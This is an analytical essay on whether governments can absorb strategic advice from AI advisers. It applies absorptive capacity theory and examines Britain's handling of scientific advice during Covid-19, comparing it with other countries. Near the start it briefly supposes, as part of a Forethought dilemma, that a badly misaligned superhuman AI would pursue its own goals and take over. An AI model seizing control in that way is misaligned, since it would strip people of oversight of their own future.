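# Whether Institutions Can Use Strategic Advice from AI: Judging It, Trusting It and Acting on It

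## The question and the idea of absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. The idea comes from research on business innovation around 1990, and it helps to explain why some firms profit from discoveries made elsewhere and others don't. AI systems may soon give better strategic advice than human experts do. Strategic advice here means advice on consequential choices with long horizons, contested aims and little or late feedback. Whether a government would make better decisions as a result depends on its absorptive capacity as well as on the quality of the advice.

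Take an invented case. On a Monday a cabinet receives an analysis from an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that examines a choice and recommends a course, and does more than draft or summarise. A strain of avian influenza is circulating on the country's poultry farms. The analysis gives a substantial probability that the strain will adapt to spread between people, and it recommends killing every commercial flock in the country by the following Monday. The cull would ruin thousands of farmers. Most voters would hate it, and nobody could undo it. Suppose also that the advice is honest and competent. The cabinet still has four things to do:

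1. Obtain the advice. Somebody in government must have access to a capable system, permission to show it the farm and laboratory data, and the sense to ask it the right question.
2. Judge it. Ministers and officials must tell this analysis from a bad one that reads just as well, though none of them could have written either.
3. Rely on it to the right degree. The chief veterinary officer may disagree, and so may the agriculture minister, and the cabinet has to settle how far its choice should follow the machine.
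4. Act on it in time. Legal powers, compensation and slaughter teams all have to be in place within the week.

### The deferral argument

Some people who expect very capable AI conclude that much of today's research on its consequences can wait. Call this the deferral argument. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Capable AI advisers will arrive before governments have to take the decisions in question.
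2. Those advisers will analyse the decisions better than today's researchers can.
3. Once they do, the earlier human research will add little.
4. Governments and other institutions will use the advice.
5. So research on those decisions can wait for the AI advisers.

The fourth premise usually goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Even a brilliant analysis replaces nothing if nobody opens, understands or acts on it.

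*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, states the argument and replies to it. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does AI research and progress becomes much faster than before.) The paper presents the argument as a dilemma. If AI far smarter than humans turns out badly misaligned, pursuing its own goals against ours, it will take over and the other problems will not matter. If it turns out aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems. Either way, the argument goes, only alignment needs work today. The claim that people can use aligned AI in this way assumes the fourth premise.

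If that premise is false, the case for waiting needs evidence about the recipients of advice, and work on the recipients may be worth more than work on the answers. It does not follow that every research project should carry on as before. A cabinet that cannot absorb good advice from a machine may be no better at absorbing it from a university, in which case human research loses some of its value too.

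### When waiting for AI help makes sense

Forethought accepts much of the deferral argument. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching by hand for drug candidates today matters only until the faster methods arrive and produce far more. The paper makes a similar argument about nanotechnology and technologies for shaping human preferences. They will probably come late, so preparing for them now has limited value, though a few people should still learn about them in case they affect other problems.

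Waiting for better AI to help with a problem fails when the problem arrives first. AI that can disrupt public reasoning may come earlier than AI that can help govern that disruption. A group that uses mid-level AI to seize a country will also control any better AI that comes later, so nobody else can use it to restore the balance of power.

Waiting also fails when an opportunity closes early. States are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and new institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, with or without superintelligent help. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Two rival powers might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, and would sign an agreement to share them, but once one has won, it has no reason to sign.

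These exceptions all concern timing, so they would hold even if every government followed good AI advice exactly. Only Forethought's remaining reasons, which concern the people receiving the advice, bear on the fourth premise.

Procurement rules and worries about data privacy can keep decision-makers from using advanced AI at key moments. Forethought wrote in March 2025 that civil servants in the United States and Britain who work on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Decision-makers who do have access may still be slow to use AI because they are unfamiliar with it or don't trust it. They may also expect to dislike its advice even if it is correct, and follow only the parts that appeal to them. Forethought notes that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet they choose advisers to a significant degree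 by personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. Since officials already decline better advice, it is not obvious that a further improvement in quality would change this habit.

If humans stay in charge, their choices will also depend partly on what they already know and believe, which may not adapt quickly enough once events speed up. How well they keep up could depend greatly on whether they have already spent time learning the background. Forethought therefore wants governments to train staff now to use AI advice.

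Most of these claims are conditional, such as that decision-makers "might" dislike the advice or that delays "could" happen. Forethought names plausible obstacles but doesn't measure them. It also doesn't explain why background knowledge should matter so much when an AI can supply it on request, clearly and as often as needed. A thirty-five-year-old theory about corporate laboratories offers an explanation.

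### Recognising, assimilating and applying

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) asked what lets a firm exploit knowledge it did not produce. They distinguished three abilities: recognising the value of new outside information, assimilating it, and applying it to commercial ends. They argued that all three depend largely on prior related knowledge, which can be anything from a shared vocabulary to familiarity with the latest results in a field.

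They base this on the psychology of learning. People store new material by linking it to concepts they already have, so those who have more concepts in an area learn more from the same exposure. In one of their examples, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who didn't, partly because they better understood what programming concepts mean. Learners have to work through many practice problems on the early material before it helps with later material, so brief exposure is not enough.

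In the cabinet example, suppose the influenza analysis depends on how many mutations separate the farm strain from one that binds well to human cells. A minister who is new to the idea can follow each sentence and still not know which one the conclusion depends on. She can ask the AI adviser, which may explain it very well, but on this account an hour's explanation on Monday afternoon is a poor substitute for having worked through such questions before.

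The theory also bears on the deferral argument's third premise, that earlier human research will add little once AI can do better. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm's research and development both produces new knowledge and keeps the firm's people able to follow what others produce. Officials who carried out a study on pandemic culls, for example, can use what they learned to spot what is new in an AI system's answer, even if the AI's findings are better than theirs. This justifies less research than one might hope, because the benefit goes to whoever did the work. A study by an outside institute doesn't add to the cabinet's absorptive capacity if no official reads it.

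Cohen and Levinthal say that a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity when outside knowledge is so easy to take in that nobody needs special expertise. Prior research matters more as learning gets harder. A defender of deferral could therefore reply that good AI advisers will make learning easy. Whether they will is an empirical question, and they would have to make the advice easier to judge as well as to understand.

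The evidence behind the original theory is indirect. Cohen and Levinthal reasoned that if absorptive capacity matters to firms, their research spending should depend on how much there is to learn and how hard it is to learn, and they tested predictions about that spending. Such a test can show that firms behave as though the capacity were valuable, but it is not a direct observation of anyone absorbing knowledge.

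### Gatekeepers, bought expertise and lockout

An organisation's absorptive capacity depends on how well its members pass knowledge to one another, as well as on what each of them knows. Many organisations rely on a gatekeeper, a person or unit that monitors outside knowledge and translates it for everyone else. In a government this might be a chief scientist or a central AI unit.

Cohen and Levinthal see two difficulties with relying on a single gatekeeper. The first is that when a field changes rapidly and unpredictably, nobody can know in advance which part of the organisation will need a given piece of news, so the gatekeeper will send some of it to the wrong place or nowhere. They therefore recommend exposing a broad range of people to the outside world. The second, which holds even in calm periods, is that the gatekeeper's colleagues need enough background to follow what the gatekeeper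 translates for them. Even a brilliant chief scientist who briefs a cabinet of lawyers and party organisers can convey only what they are able to understand. But if everybody shares the same specialised language, they talk to one another easily and stop taking in ideas from outsiders, which can lead to what managers call the not-invented-here syndrome.

An organisation that lacks absorptive capacity can try to buy it by hiring specialists, paying consultants or taking over another firm. Cohen and Levinthal think this has limited effect when the new knowledge has to fit with the firm's other activities, because much of what makes outside knowledge usable is specific to the firm. People need to know its routines, its needs and whom to ask, and most of that is unwritten and learned only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite a finding by Lee and Allen that firms take considerable time to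 integrate new technical staff, and a 1977 defence of Bell Labs on the ground that its researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the telephone company's own problems. An AI adviser is an extreme case of bought capacity. For example, it may know more virology than anyone in the institution it advises without knowing that the agriculture ministry's slaughter contracts lapsed in March.

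The theory's most worrying claim is that a firm that stops investing in its absorptive capacity in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new information there, however valuable the information becomes. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout, and it has two causes. First, the firm cannot read the intermediate signs of progress, so it does not revise its view of what the field has to offer and sees no reason to invest. It needs some absorptive capacity to see what more would be worth. Second, knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, so a firm that skipped the early stages has to pay more to reach a given level later, and may rationally decline to do so even after it has noticed what it missed.

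Organisations with little absorptive capacity also tend to look for new ideas only after a failure, while those with more look for them unprompted. Waiting for a failure is risky for a government facing irreversible decisions, because it may not be able to undo the damage.

Cohen and Levinthal deduced lockout from their theory and illustrated it with examples such as the makers of electromechanical calculators, a number of whom left the industry when electronics arrived. They did not measure how often lockout happens or how long it lasts. Lockout is worse in governments than in firms, because a ministry that can no longer follow its field keeps making decisions, whereas a calculator company in that condition goes out of business and its customers buy elsewhere.

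The original concept did not separate understanding new knowledge from changing what an organisation does because of it. Shaker Zahra and Gerard George made that distinction in 2002, and *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations* (Butler and Ferlie, 2019) sets out the resulting model. Potential absorptive capacity covers acquisition, the ability to identify and obtain relevant outside knowledge, and assimilation, the routines by which an organisation analyses and understands it. Realised absorptive capacity covers transformation, in which the organisation combines the new knowledge with what it already has, and exploitation, in which it extends its existing competences or creates new ones. A cabinet that fully understands the influenza analysis but responds only by commissioning a review has high potential capacity and no realised capacity. Something has to start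 the process, such as a crisis or a performance failure, and the gap between potential and realised capacity stays open unless the organisation has ways of spreading what its specialists have understood.

### From firms to governments

*Absorptive Capacity in a Non-Market Environment*, by Harvey, Skelcher and colleagues, reviews the conceptual and methodological problems of applying the idea to bodies with no competitors or profits, and concludes that it has value for public organisations. In support, it offers a set of propositions for others to test. According to Butler and Ferlie, its reasoning relies on British reforms that imitate market pressure by judging public agencies on results and penalising poor performers. That describes a hospital fairly well but a cabinet less well, since nobody scores decisions about war or pandemic risk each year.

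Some of the most detailed evidence also comes from a hospital. Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008), in *Absorptive Capacity*, followed three organisations over several years, including a hospital trust in northern England that had received zero stars out of three in the national ratings of 2002. A new chief executive arrived the following June. Within three days she had dismissed more than half the directors. She replaced them with people who had good outside contacts, including the head of the unit that collected performance data from every trust in the region. The new team met each Monday to share what they were hearing. Much of what the trust took in was simply copied from other hospitals, but it gained a star in 2004 and another in 2005.

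This case fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory fairly well, although it looks like a success for bought capacity, which they advised against. The recruits already knew the health service from the inside, so they brought unwritten knowledge that a consultant or an AI system would have lacked. Some of the improvement may also have come from knowing what the assessors wanted rather than from better care, since the new director had been running the assessment.

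Butler and Ferlie's own study took place in a police force and a local education partnership in England, which worked with the researchers to develop project-management tools. They found that the model needed changing for public agencies. Skilled people in the right positions had to turn obstructive routines into helpful ones at every stage, not just when the knowledge was applied. Project managers did this best because high-level politics constrained them less. That is encouraging for middle managers with a new planning tool, but less so for ministers deciding on a cull, who are highly exposed to such politics.

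Surveys of civil servants give a broader but less detailed picture. Bédard and Ouimet (2012) questioned analysts in 17 Quebec ministries for *Cognizance and Consultation of Randomized Controlled Trials among Ministerial Policy Analysts*. They found that fairly large numbers had never heard of randomised controlled trials, which researchers generally treat as the gold standard of evidence. An analyst who does not know what a trial is fails at the first step, because they cannot recognise that one report deserves more weight than another.

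A large survey by Ouimet, Bédard and colleagues, also of policy analysts in Quebec's ministries, examined which factors are associated with consulting academic research. Direct contact with researchers was among the strongest, but barely ahead of access to bibliographic databases, type of training, continuing professional development and a belief that research is relevant. Each factor alone predicted rather little. In simulations, only changing several at once made a large difference, and the results varied widely between policy sectors. Bédard (2015), in *The Mobilization of Scientific Evidence by Public Policy Analysts*, fitted an absorptive-capacity model to data on Quebec analysts and reported considerable effects for physical access to research and for field of training. These studies measured analysts at one point in time, so they cannot rule out that people who like research seek out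 access to it. Still, they give little reason to expect a single measure, such as giving every analyst a licence for an AI model, to be enough.

In Norway, the basic training is in place. Science Norway reports a large study in which almost all the civil servants were highly educated and could read research articles competently, and nearly one in ten had been a researcher. Yet Taran Mari Thune, who led the analysis, found that they tended to consult the research that was easiest to find. AlphaGalileo's *Individual use of research among civil servants* describes a related thesis by Kari-Elisabeth Vambeseth Skogen, with more than 1,600 survey responses from all ministries but one. Staff at every level told her that using research was important in their daily work. The University of Oslo's *Civil servants use research in different ways* reports that ministries largely leave it to each individual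 to decide how to do so. So the right education does not determine which research officials use, and their saying that research matters is weak evidence that it changed a decision.

This literature gives the deferral argument some support. Landry, Amara and Lamari's *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* divides the use of research into six rungs: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. It found the main barriers at the bottom, between no transmission and transmission. If research mostly fails because it never reaches anybody, an AI adviser that finds the relevant work and delivers it in plain language would remove the biggest obstacle. The Norwegian finding about easy sources also supports the argument, since AI can make almost any source easy. But the ladder describes how far researchers get with their own findings, most of which no government is waiting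 for. Advice that a government has asked for starts several rungs up, past the main barriers.

For *The Place of Research-based Evidence in Policymaking*, Arnold, Kolarz and colleagues (2015) interviewed senior staff in Britain, the Netherlands, Finland and the European Commission across six policy areas. They concluded that ministries' absorptive capacity had been rising. Smaller budgets had left ministries with fewer staff, who needed to be more capable. Britain had also placed a scientific adviser in each ministry, which roughly matches the wider set of receivers that Cohen and Levinthal recommend. The study had only one or two interviews per ministry and hardly any information about ministers themselves, so its conclusion reflects how officials see their own institutions.

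They also observed that high-level advisory councils, which could in principle coordinate policy across a whole government, had little influence that officials in individual ministries could see. Countries with strong government laboratories or close ties to research institutes seemed to have fewer research-capable people inside the ministries, so reliable outside expertise appears to reduce a ministry's own. Nobody knows whether AI advisers will have the same effect, but they are easier for a ministry to consult than any earlier source of outside expertise.

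The concept may be too loose to support these inferences. In *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, Lewin, Massini and Peeters (2011) counted more than 10,000 works that cited it, and complained that the routines and processes behind it remained a black box. Easterby-Smith and colleagues describe an earlier review by Lane, Koka and Pathak of 289 articles in leading journals, which found that only 64 discussed the concept fully and four seriously tried to extend it. The reviewers called the result reification, meaning that scholars had come to treat absorptive capacity as a thing that organisations possess and had stopped asking what it consists of.

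Absorptive capacity can become a circular explanation. If we infer that an organisation has high capacity because it used some new knowledge, we cannot then use that capacity to explain why it did so. To avoid this, we can replace the single quantity with parts that we can observe separately, before the advice arrives: whether officials have access to the system, whether they have worked on related problems, whether anybody has the job of passing the analysis on, and whether the person who understands it has the authority to act.

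### Why strategic advice is harder to absorb

Most of the evidence above concerns technical or professional knowledge, such as a production process or a way of filling hospital beds. There are reasons to expect that institutions will find strategic advice harder to absorb.

Feedback is one. In Cohen and Levinthal's account, people learn through practice on many related problems. A chemical plant that adopts a new process will find out whether costs fall. But if the cabinet orders the cull and it works, there is no pandemic, and many people will conclude that there was never going to be one. The cabinet cannot tell from the outcome whether its adviser was right, so it learns little that would help with the next such decision. Lockout should also be harder to escape in these conditions, because evidence that might correct a mistaken view of the adviser comes late or not at all.

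Governments also lack the broad agreement on aims that let Cohen and Levinthal define application in firms as application "to commercial ends". The officials whom Arnold and colleagues interviewed accepted that political, electoral, financial and diplomatic pressures properly shape policy alongside evidence. Rejecting good advice is therefore not always a failure to absorb it. A minister may understand the influenza analysis and still prefer running the risk to ruining the farmers. From outside, her refusal looks the same as that of a colleague who did not understand the analysis. This makes absorption of strategic advice hard to measure, and it lets the colleague present a failure to understand as a disagreement about priorities.

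Finally, the person who receives strategic advice often has something to lose by following it. In another of Easterby-Smith and colleagues' cases, a small internet company in northern England bought a series of struggling competitors. The first four purchases brought equipment and customers, changed little inside the company, and caused no trouble. The fifth brought a better way of selling, which relied more on looking after existing customers and less on cold calls to new ones, and this put jobs and reputations at stake. The training manager and the sales manager fought over it, the training manager won the support of senior management, and the sales manager and several of his staff left. The company was as able to understand what it had bought as before, but this time some of its staff stood to lose if the company used it. Easterby-Smith and colleagues conclude that access to outside knowledge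 depends mainly on the powers that go with a person's position, while its use inside the organisation depends mainly on particular people pushing it through.

People with a stake in a decision can also use their prior knowledge to resist advice instead of evaluating it. In the third of their cases, a British chemical plant wanted money to test a radically cheaper production process. Scientists at the company's head office, who had more relevant background than almost anyone, opposed it because they had tried the same thing ten or fifteen years earlier and failed. They may have been right, as the story ends before the process had proved itself. In the invented cabinet, the agriculture minister knows the most about poultry farming and is best able to find a real flaw in the analysis, but the cull is also likely to end her career.

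## How governments took in scientific advice during Covid-19

Britain's response to Covid-19 is one of the best-documented cases of expert advice reaching a government that had only days to decide. The country had leading epidemiologists and an established procedure for consulting them, and ministers repeatedly told the public that they were following the science. A public inquiry has since questioned both the scientists and the ministers. Some of the advice was late or uncertain, so this case, unlike the invented cull, does not isolate the recipient's role, but it shows in some detail where advice was held up.

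### How SAGE worked

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a committee that the UK government assembles for a crisis and stands down afterwards. Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, called its first meeting on Covid-19 for 22 January 2020. He chaired it with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England. They drew up the first list of experts with the committee's secretariat, and Vallance later admitted a tendency to pick people who were already known. By February 2022 SAGE had met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists had contributed. These details come from *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which Hallett chairs.

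Ministers received most of their scientific advice through SAGE and its sub-groups. They could also get advice from departmental chief scientists and public agencies, the director of the Government Office for Science told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The most influential sub-group was SPI-M-O, a committee of epidemic modellers. One participant said that teams from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the committee, and thought a broader group would have given more robust advice.

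Officials set many of the questions. Until May 2020 these came mainly from the secretariat of COBR, the committee that runs the government's response to emergencies, and then from a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office. The modellers also set themselves a good deal of work. Vallance told the inquiry that officials' questions were often too fine-grained for the evidence available, and the chair of the behavioural science group found some of those he received unclear or vague. Departments also bypassed the system and approached the sub-groups directly, with deadlines that one chair called almost impossible. The scientists often had to clarify or rewrite a question before they could start on it, which delayed the answer.

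SAGE's answers reached ministers by two routes. Its secretariat wrote the minutes as a consensus statement, which the chairs approved and sent around government. Vallance and Whitty also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person. Departments could send observers to listen to the debate, though Hallett doubts that they generally felt able to challenge the minutes.

The consensus format goes back to a review of the 2009 swine flu response, which recommended giving ministers one rounded statement of the science. Critics think the format hid too much, because the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally graded how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling committee, argued that presenting a single view steers ministers towards a single policy. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, replied that a prime minister who heard several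 expert opinions would ask which expert to believe, and would end up following one person instead of a view that many people had tested. His reply is persuasive, but it assumes that the recipient can't weigh the opinions. Advisers have to settle more of their disagreements beforehand when a government is less able to absorb advice.

Reaching a consensus also takes time. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling committee, SPI-M-O, put the delay at two calendar days at most. A modeller described a much longer delay in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). A centre at Imperial published its first estimate of the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, on 11 February 2020. SPI-M-O did not report its own estimates until after 1 March, because it wanted comparable figures from several independent groups. Medley may have been counting the time spent agreeing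 a text, and the modeller the time spent waiting for corroboration. If so, both can be right, but the wait for corroboration mattered more.

SAGE received very little feedback on its advice. Vallance and Whitty did not tell its scientists what ministers had said, which protected them from political pressure but also left them unsure how their advice was used. Lucy Yardley, a psychologist who co-chaired the behavioural group, said it was almost entirely guesswork which decisions their advice had affected. Without such feedback, advisers have little chance of making their next advice more useful.

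### March 2020

Medley told the inquiry that it was clear as early as February that the epidemic would overwhelm the National Health Service, and that civil servants would have known of the concern, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. On 10 March the Imperial modeller Neil Ferguson emailed a paper on the timing of restrictions to Ben Warner, an adviser in Downing Street. Counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) recalled Ferguson's evidence that he would not have done this if he had been satisfied that SAGE's discussions were reaching the government properly. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimated. On 16 March the government asked people to avoid contact with others and isolate if they or someone in their household had symptoms. It imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

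The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* adds that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

A week's delay matters a great deal when an epidemic doubles every few days. In the statement, the same modeller estimated with hindsight that the doubling time in mid-March was between 3.7 and 4.2 days. If infections double every d days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/d), which is about 3.4 for a doubling time of four days and about 3.2 to 3.7 across the modeller's range.

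Ministers ignored some warnings, but much of the failure came earlier, when they sought advice without stating their aims or which measures they would rule out. John Edmunds, another modeller, told the inquiry that his committee was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he could not tell whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The scientists therefore guessed at what ministers would tolerate, and in early March they spent too little time on lockdown, which ministers adopted before the end of the month. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* states that when the governments first considered a mandatory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one.

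This failure is easy to miss because nobody rejected any advice. The Welsh Government did no better. When a senior scientist there asked at his first meeting what the strategy was, he was told, in effect, that it was to reduce harm, and he never got a clearer answer.

In mid-March the government also set up a new layer of ministerial groups, and Vallance said that for the next two months it was less clear how scientific advice was feeding into them. *Decision making in a crisis*, a study of the government's first responses, criticises the initial response for lacking a long-term strategy and clear responsibilities and for using evidence poorly. But it praises the chancellor's economic support measures from the same weeks, which had clear objectives and which officials developed closely with the people who would use them. The government could therefore take in outside knowledge quickly when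 it knew what it wanted to achieve.

### September 2020

By the autumn several of these faults had eased. The taskforce was sorting and tracking its requests to the scientists, and ministers had six months' experience of the disease. On 21 September, with infections rising, SAGE gave them a shortlist of measures to consider immediately. The list included a "circuit breaker" (a short lockdown meant to bring infections down), working from home, ending indoor mixing between households, closing bars and restaurants, and moving university teaching online. The next day Johnson asked people to work from home if they could and ordered pubs to close at ten in the evening. He did not adopt the circuit breaker, and at the end of October he announced a second national lockdown.

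The scientists had raised the option, and Johnson had also sought other opinions. On 20 September he met dissenting scientists, among them the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan, and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. The inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that before the pandemic ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options, and had done too little to challenge what they received. In September 2020, by contrast, the prime minister heard a wide range of opinion and challenged it. It is doubtful whether this improved the decision. Someone who can't tell which of two epidemiologists has the better argument may pick the one whose conclusion he prefers, and a wider choice of experts then makes it easier to avoid unwelcome advice.

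There were respectable reasons to refuse a circuit breaker. A lockdown leads to lost jobs and schooling, and ministers have to weigh those losses against infections. But they could not do this, because Britain had no economic equivalent of SAGE and relied on the Treasury, which had no model of what a circuit breaker would cost and did not think it could build one. In its briefing to the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, the Treasury called the circuit breaker "catastrophic" and advised him to push back strongly. Hallett points out that the briefing contained no analysis of the economic cost of going without one. An epidemic left to grow also keeps customers at home, and it may lead to a longer lockdown later.

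In September, the government knew that SAGE had suggested a circuit breaker, a short lockdown, but did not rely on that advice. It had assessed only one side of the trade-off. I would not call its decision a failure to understand SAGE. Whether the circuit breaker would have worked is a separate question. Wales tried a 17-day version from 23 October, and infections there were rising again within weeks.

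### Dexamethasone

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that doctors have used for decades. In March 2020 researchers at Oxford, led by Peter Horby and Martin Landray, began RECOVERY, a large trial in hospitals across Britain. It randomly assigned Covid-19 patients to one of several drugs or to usual care alone. On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths, and the health service approved it for hospital patients the same day.

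The trial compared 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone with 4,321 who did not. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those not given it. Among patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator, the figures were 23.3% and 26.2%. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit.

Each step that went badly in March went well here. The researchers asked a narrow question, which drugs reduce deaths in hospital, and everyone concerned agreed on the aim. The answer was easy to understand, and random assignment gave doctors a reason to trust it even if they didn't know the researchers or why the drug worked. Doctors could act at once because the drug was already available and they only had to prescribe it, without any minister having to ruin an industry or close a school.

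The evidence for dexamethasone was better than anything SAGE had about lockdowns, but the prime minister hardly needed to absorb it. Hospital doctors were the ones who had to change what they did, and they had spent years learning to read trials. Their training is a clear example of what Cohen and Levinthal call prior related knowledge, which many of the analysts in Quebec's ministries lacked. If an AI adviser finds another treatment like dexamethasone, there is good reason to expect hospitals to use it. The case gives much less reason to expect a cabinet to absorb an AI's advice about a cull, even if the evidence is good.

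### Ministers and numbers

Vallance kept a diary during the pandemic, and the inquiry has published parts of it. On 11 June 2020, days before the dexamethasone result, he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". The dexamethasone trial shows why the distinction matters, since nobody can work out from the relative figures alone how many lives the drug would save. For patients on ventilators, it cut the risk of death by more than a quarter in relative terms and by about 12 percentage points in absolute terms, or one death avoided for every eight patients treated. For those on oxygen alone, the relative cut was about a tenth and the absolute cut about 3 points, or one death avoided for every 34 or so.

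According to other entries, Johnson could remember the different types of test for one session but then forgot them again. On 22 July he struggled with the whole idea of doubling times, four months after a decision that had depended on one.

Vallance did not think Johnson was uniquely bad at this. Helen MacNamara, then the Deputy Cabinet Secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. Inattention was also part of the problem. The Independent quoted another diary entry in which Vallance complained that nobody in Downing Street or the Cabinet Office had really read the advice on keeping two metres apart or taken the time to understand it.

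The most damaging confusion was between forecasts and scenarios. A forecast estimates what will happen, such as how many cases there will be next week. A scenario works out what would happen under certain assumptions, such as no new restrictions. In autumn 2020 the modellers drafted scenarios of the worst that could reasonably happen without countermeasures. The government used them in public to help justify the second lockdown, and when the worst did not happen, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for a bad prediction.

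The inquiry then made a similar mistake. The executive summary of its second report says modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and colleagues. The inquiry calculated the 23,000 by subtracting the model's estimate from the actual total, which implies a total of about 48,000.

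Humpherson (2026), writing for the statistics regulator in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected that the wording overstated how certain the result was. He also found that the inquiry had described the wrong scenario. The model had moved both the lockdown (from 23 to 16 March) and the voluntary measures (from 16 to 9 March) a week earlier. The 23,000 therefore includes the effect of earlier voluntary measures, which is left out of the summary. A lockdown on 16 March with nothing before it would presumably have saved fewer people. The figure also cannot help to decide between the inquiry's claims that the lockdown should have come sooner and that earlier voluntary measures might have made it unnecessary, because the model changed both dates at once.

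Another reason for caution is that models of this type usually treat behaviour as constant unless a policy changes it, and in 2020 people also changed their behaviour unprompted. If some of them were already staying at home before the government told them to, a model that attributes the whole fall in contact to policy will overstate the effect of an earlier order. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected more generally that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. Heneghan is hardly a neutral critic, since he was among the dissenters at Johnson's September meeting, but the regulator agreed with him about the wording.

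Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive. He noted that the main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect, and maintained that the conclusion about timing rests on all the evidence. I think he is right about that, because when infections keep doubling, a week's delay does great harm, whatever the exact number of deaths. But the inquiry made its error while studying how governments misread models, and it had years to work where ministers had days. Careful reading would not have been enough, because Knock and colleagues' paper does not spell out which measures' dates the model changed, and the regulator found out only by asking Ferguson.

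Hallett proposes a short training course on scientific and modelling concepts for ministers and officials to take at the start of an emergency. Cohen and Levinthal's account of learning implies that a short course at that point would come too late to help much. The course is also not among the report's 19 formal recommendations, which the UK Government (2026) concentrated on in its response. The government promised measures including a refreshed register of experts and better ways of choosing them. These should improve the advice but do little to prepare the people who receive it.

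### Other ways of organising advice

The four governments of the United Kingdom used the same SAGE in different ways, which allows a rough comparison. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, wanted advice suited to Scotland and was unhappy that her ministers could not ask SAGE's scientists questions directly, so she had a Scottish advisory group set up. Ministers liked the group, but Gregor Smith, who as Chief Medical Officer was supposed to pass its advice to them, attended only eight of its 40 meetings in 2020. In Wales, the public health agency normally reached ministers only through the Chief Medical Officer. Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, could not rule out that hearing from the agency directly in the first two months of 2020 would have changed what his government did.

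Northern Ireland had the most fragile arrangement. Advice reached its ministers through the health department, particularly through two people. One of them, the department's chief scientific adviser Ian Young, was away ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020. Nobody had the job of interpreting SAGE's papers for ministers until he set up a group to do so on 27 April. Ministers later complained that they had not seen the underlying material, but Hallett found no evidence that they had asked for it. Cohen and Levinthal worried about relying on a single gatekeeper, and Northern Ireland's experience adds the more basic concern that the gatekeeper may fall ill.

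Sweden went much further in handing decisions to its experts. The constitution limits how far ministers can direct the country's independent agencies, and the Public Health Agency largely set the national approach, which relied more on recommendations than on orders. Letting advisers decide removes much of the gap between advice and action. An official commission reported in February 2022 that the preference for voluntary measures had been broadly right, but that Sweden should have taken stronger action in February and March 2020. It also found that the government had relied too one-sidedly on the agency's assessments, for which one person, the director-general, was ultimately responsible. A government that leaves decisions to its advisers still has to notice when they are wrong, and it may get worse at this for lack of practice.

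New Zealand's ministers kept control of decisions and gave their advisers a much clearer aim, which became eliminating the virus within the country. They imposed a strict national lockdown on 25 March 2020, when the country had about 200 known cases and no deaths. Nobody had to guess whether a lockdown was acceptable. A royal commission judged in 2024 that elimination had worked well, but that planning for what would follow had started too late. A clear aim may therefore help a government act quickly but leave it unprepared for when that aim no longer makes sense.

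These comparisons suggest that however a government organises scientific advice, it needs someone on the receiving end who can question it. Drawing on his experience, Vallance told the inquiry that a crisis structure needs people with enough scientific understanding "to be able to absorb the evidence", which is also the thesis of the literature on absorptive capacity. The comparisons can't show which arrangement saves the most lives, because New Zealand is a remote group of islands, Sweden has many people living alone, and the virus reached each country at a different time.

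### Advocates, brokers and "following the science"

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes four roles for scientists, which bear on how much an adviser should decide for the person advised. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in how anyone uses them. A science arbiter answers the factual questions that a decision-maker asks. An issue advocate argues for one course of action and so narrows the choice. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out a range of courses and what each would involve, and leaves the decision-maker to choose according to their own aims.

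The right role depends on the problem. Pielke imagines people in a building who learn that a tornado is approaching. They all want to survive, so information about the tornado more or less settles what they should do. He contrasts this with abortion, where people disagree about values and more science won't settle the argument. The decision to use dexamethasone was like the tornado case. The decision about a September lockdown depended a good deal on values, since reasonable people differ over how much schooling or income to give up for fewer infections.

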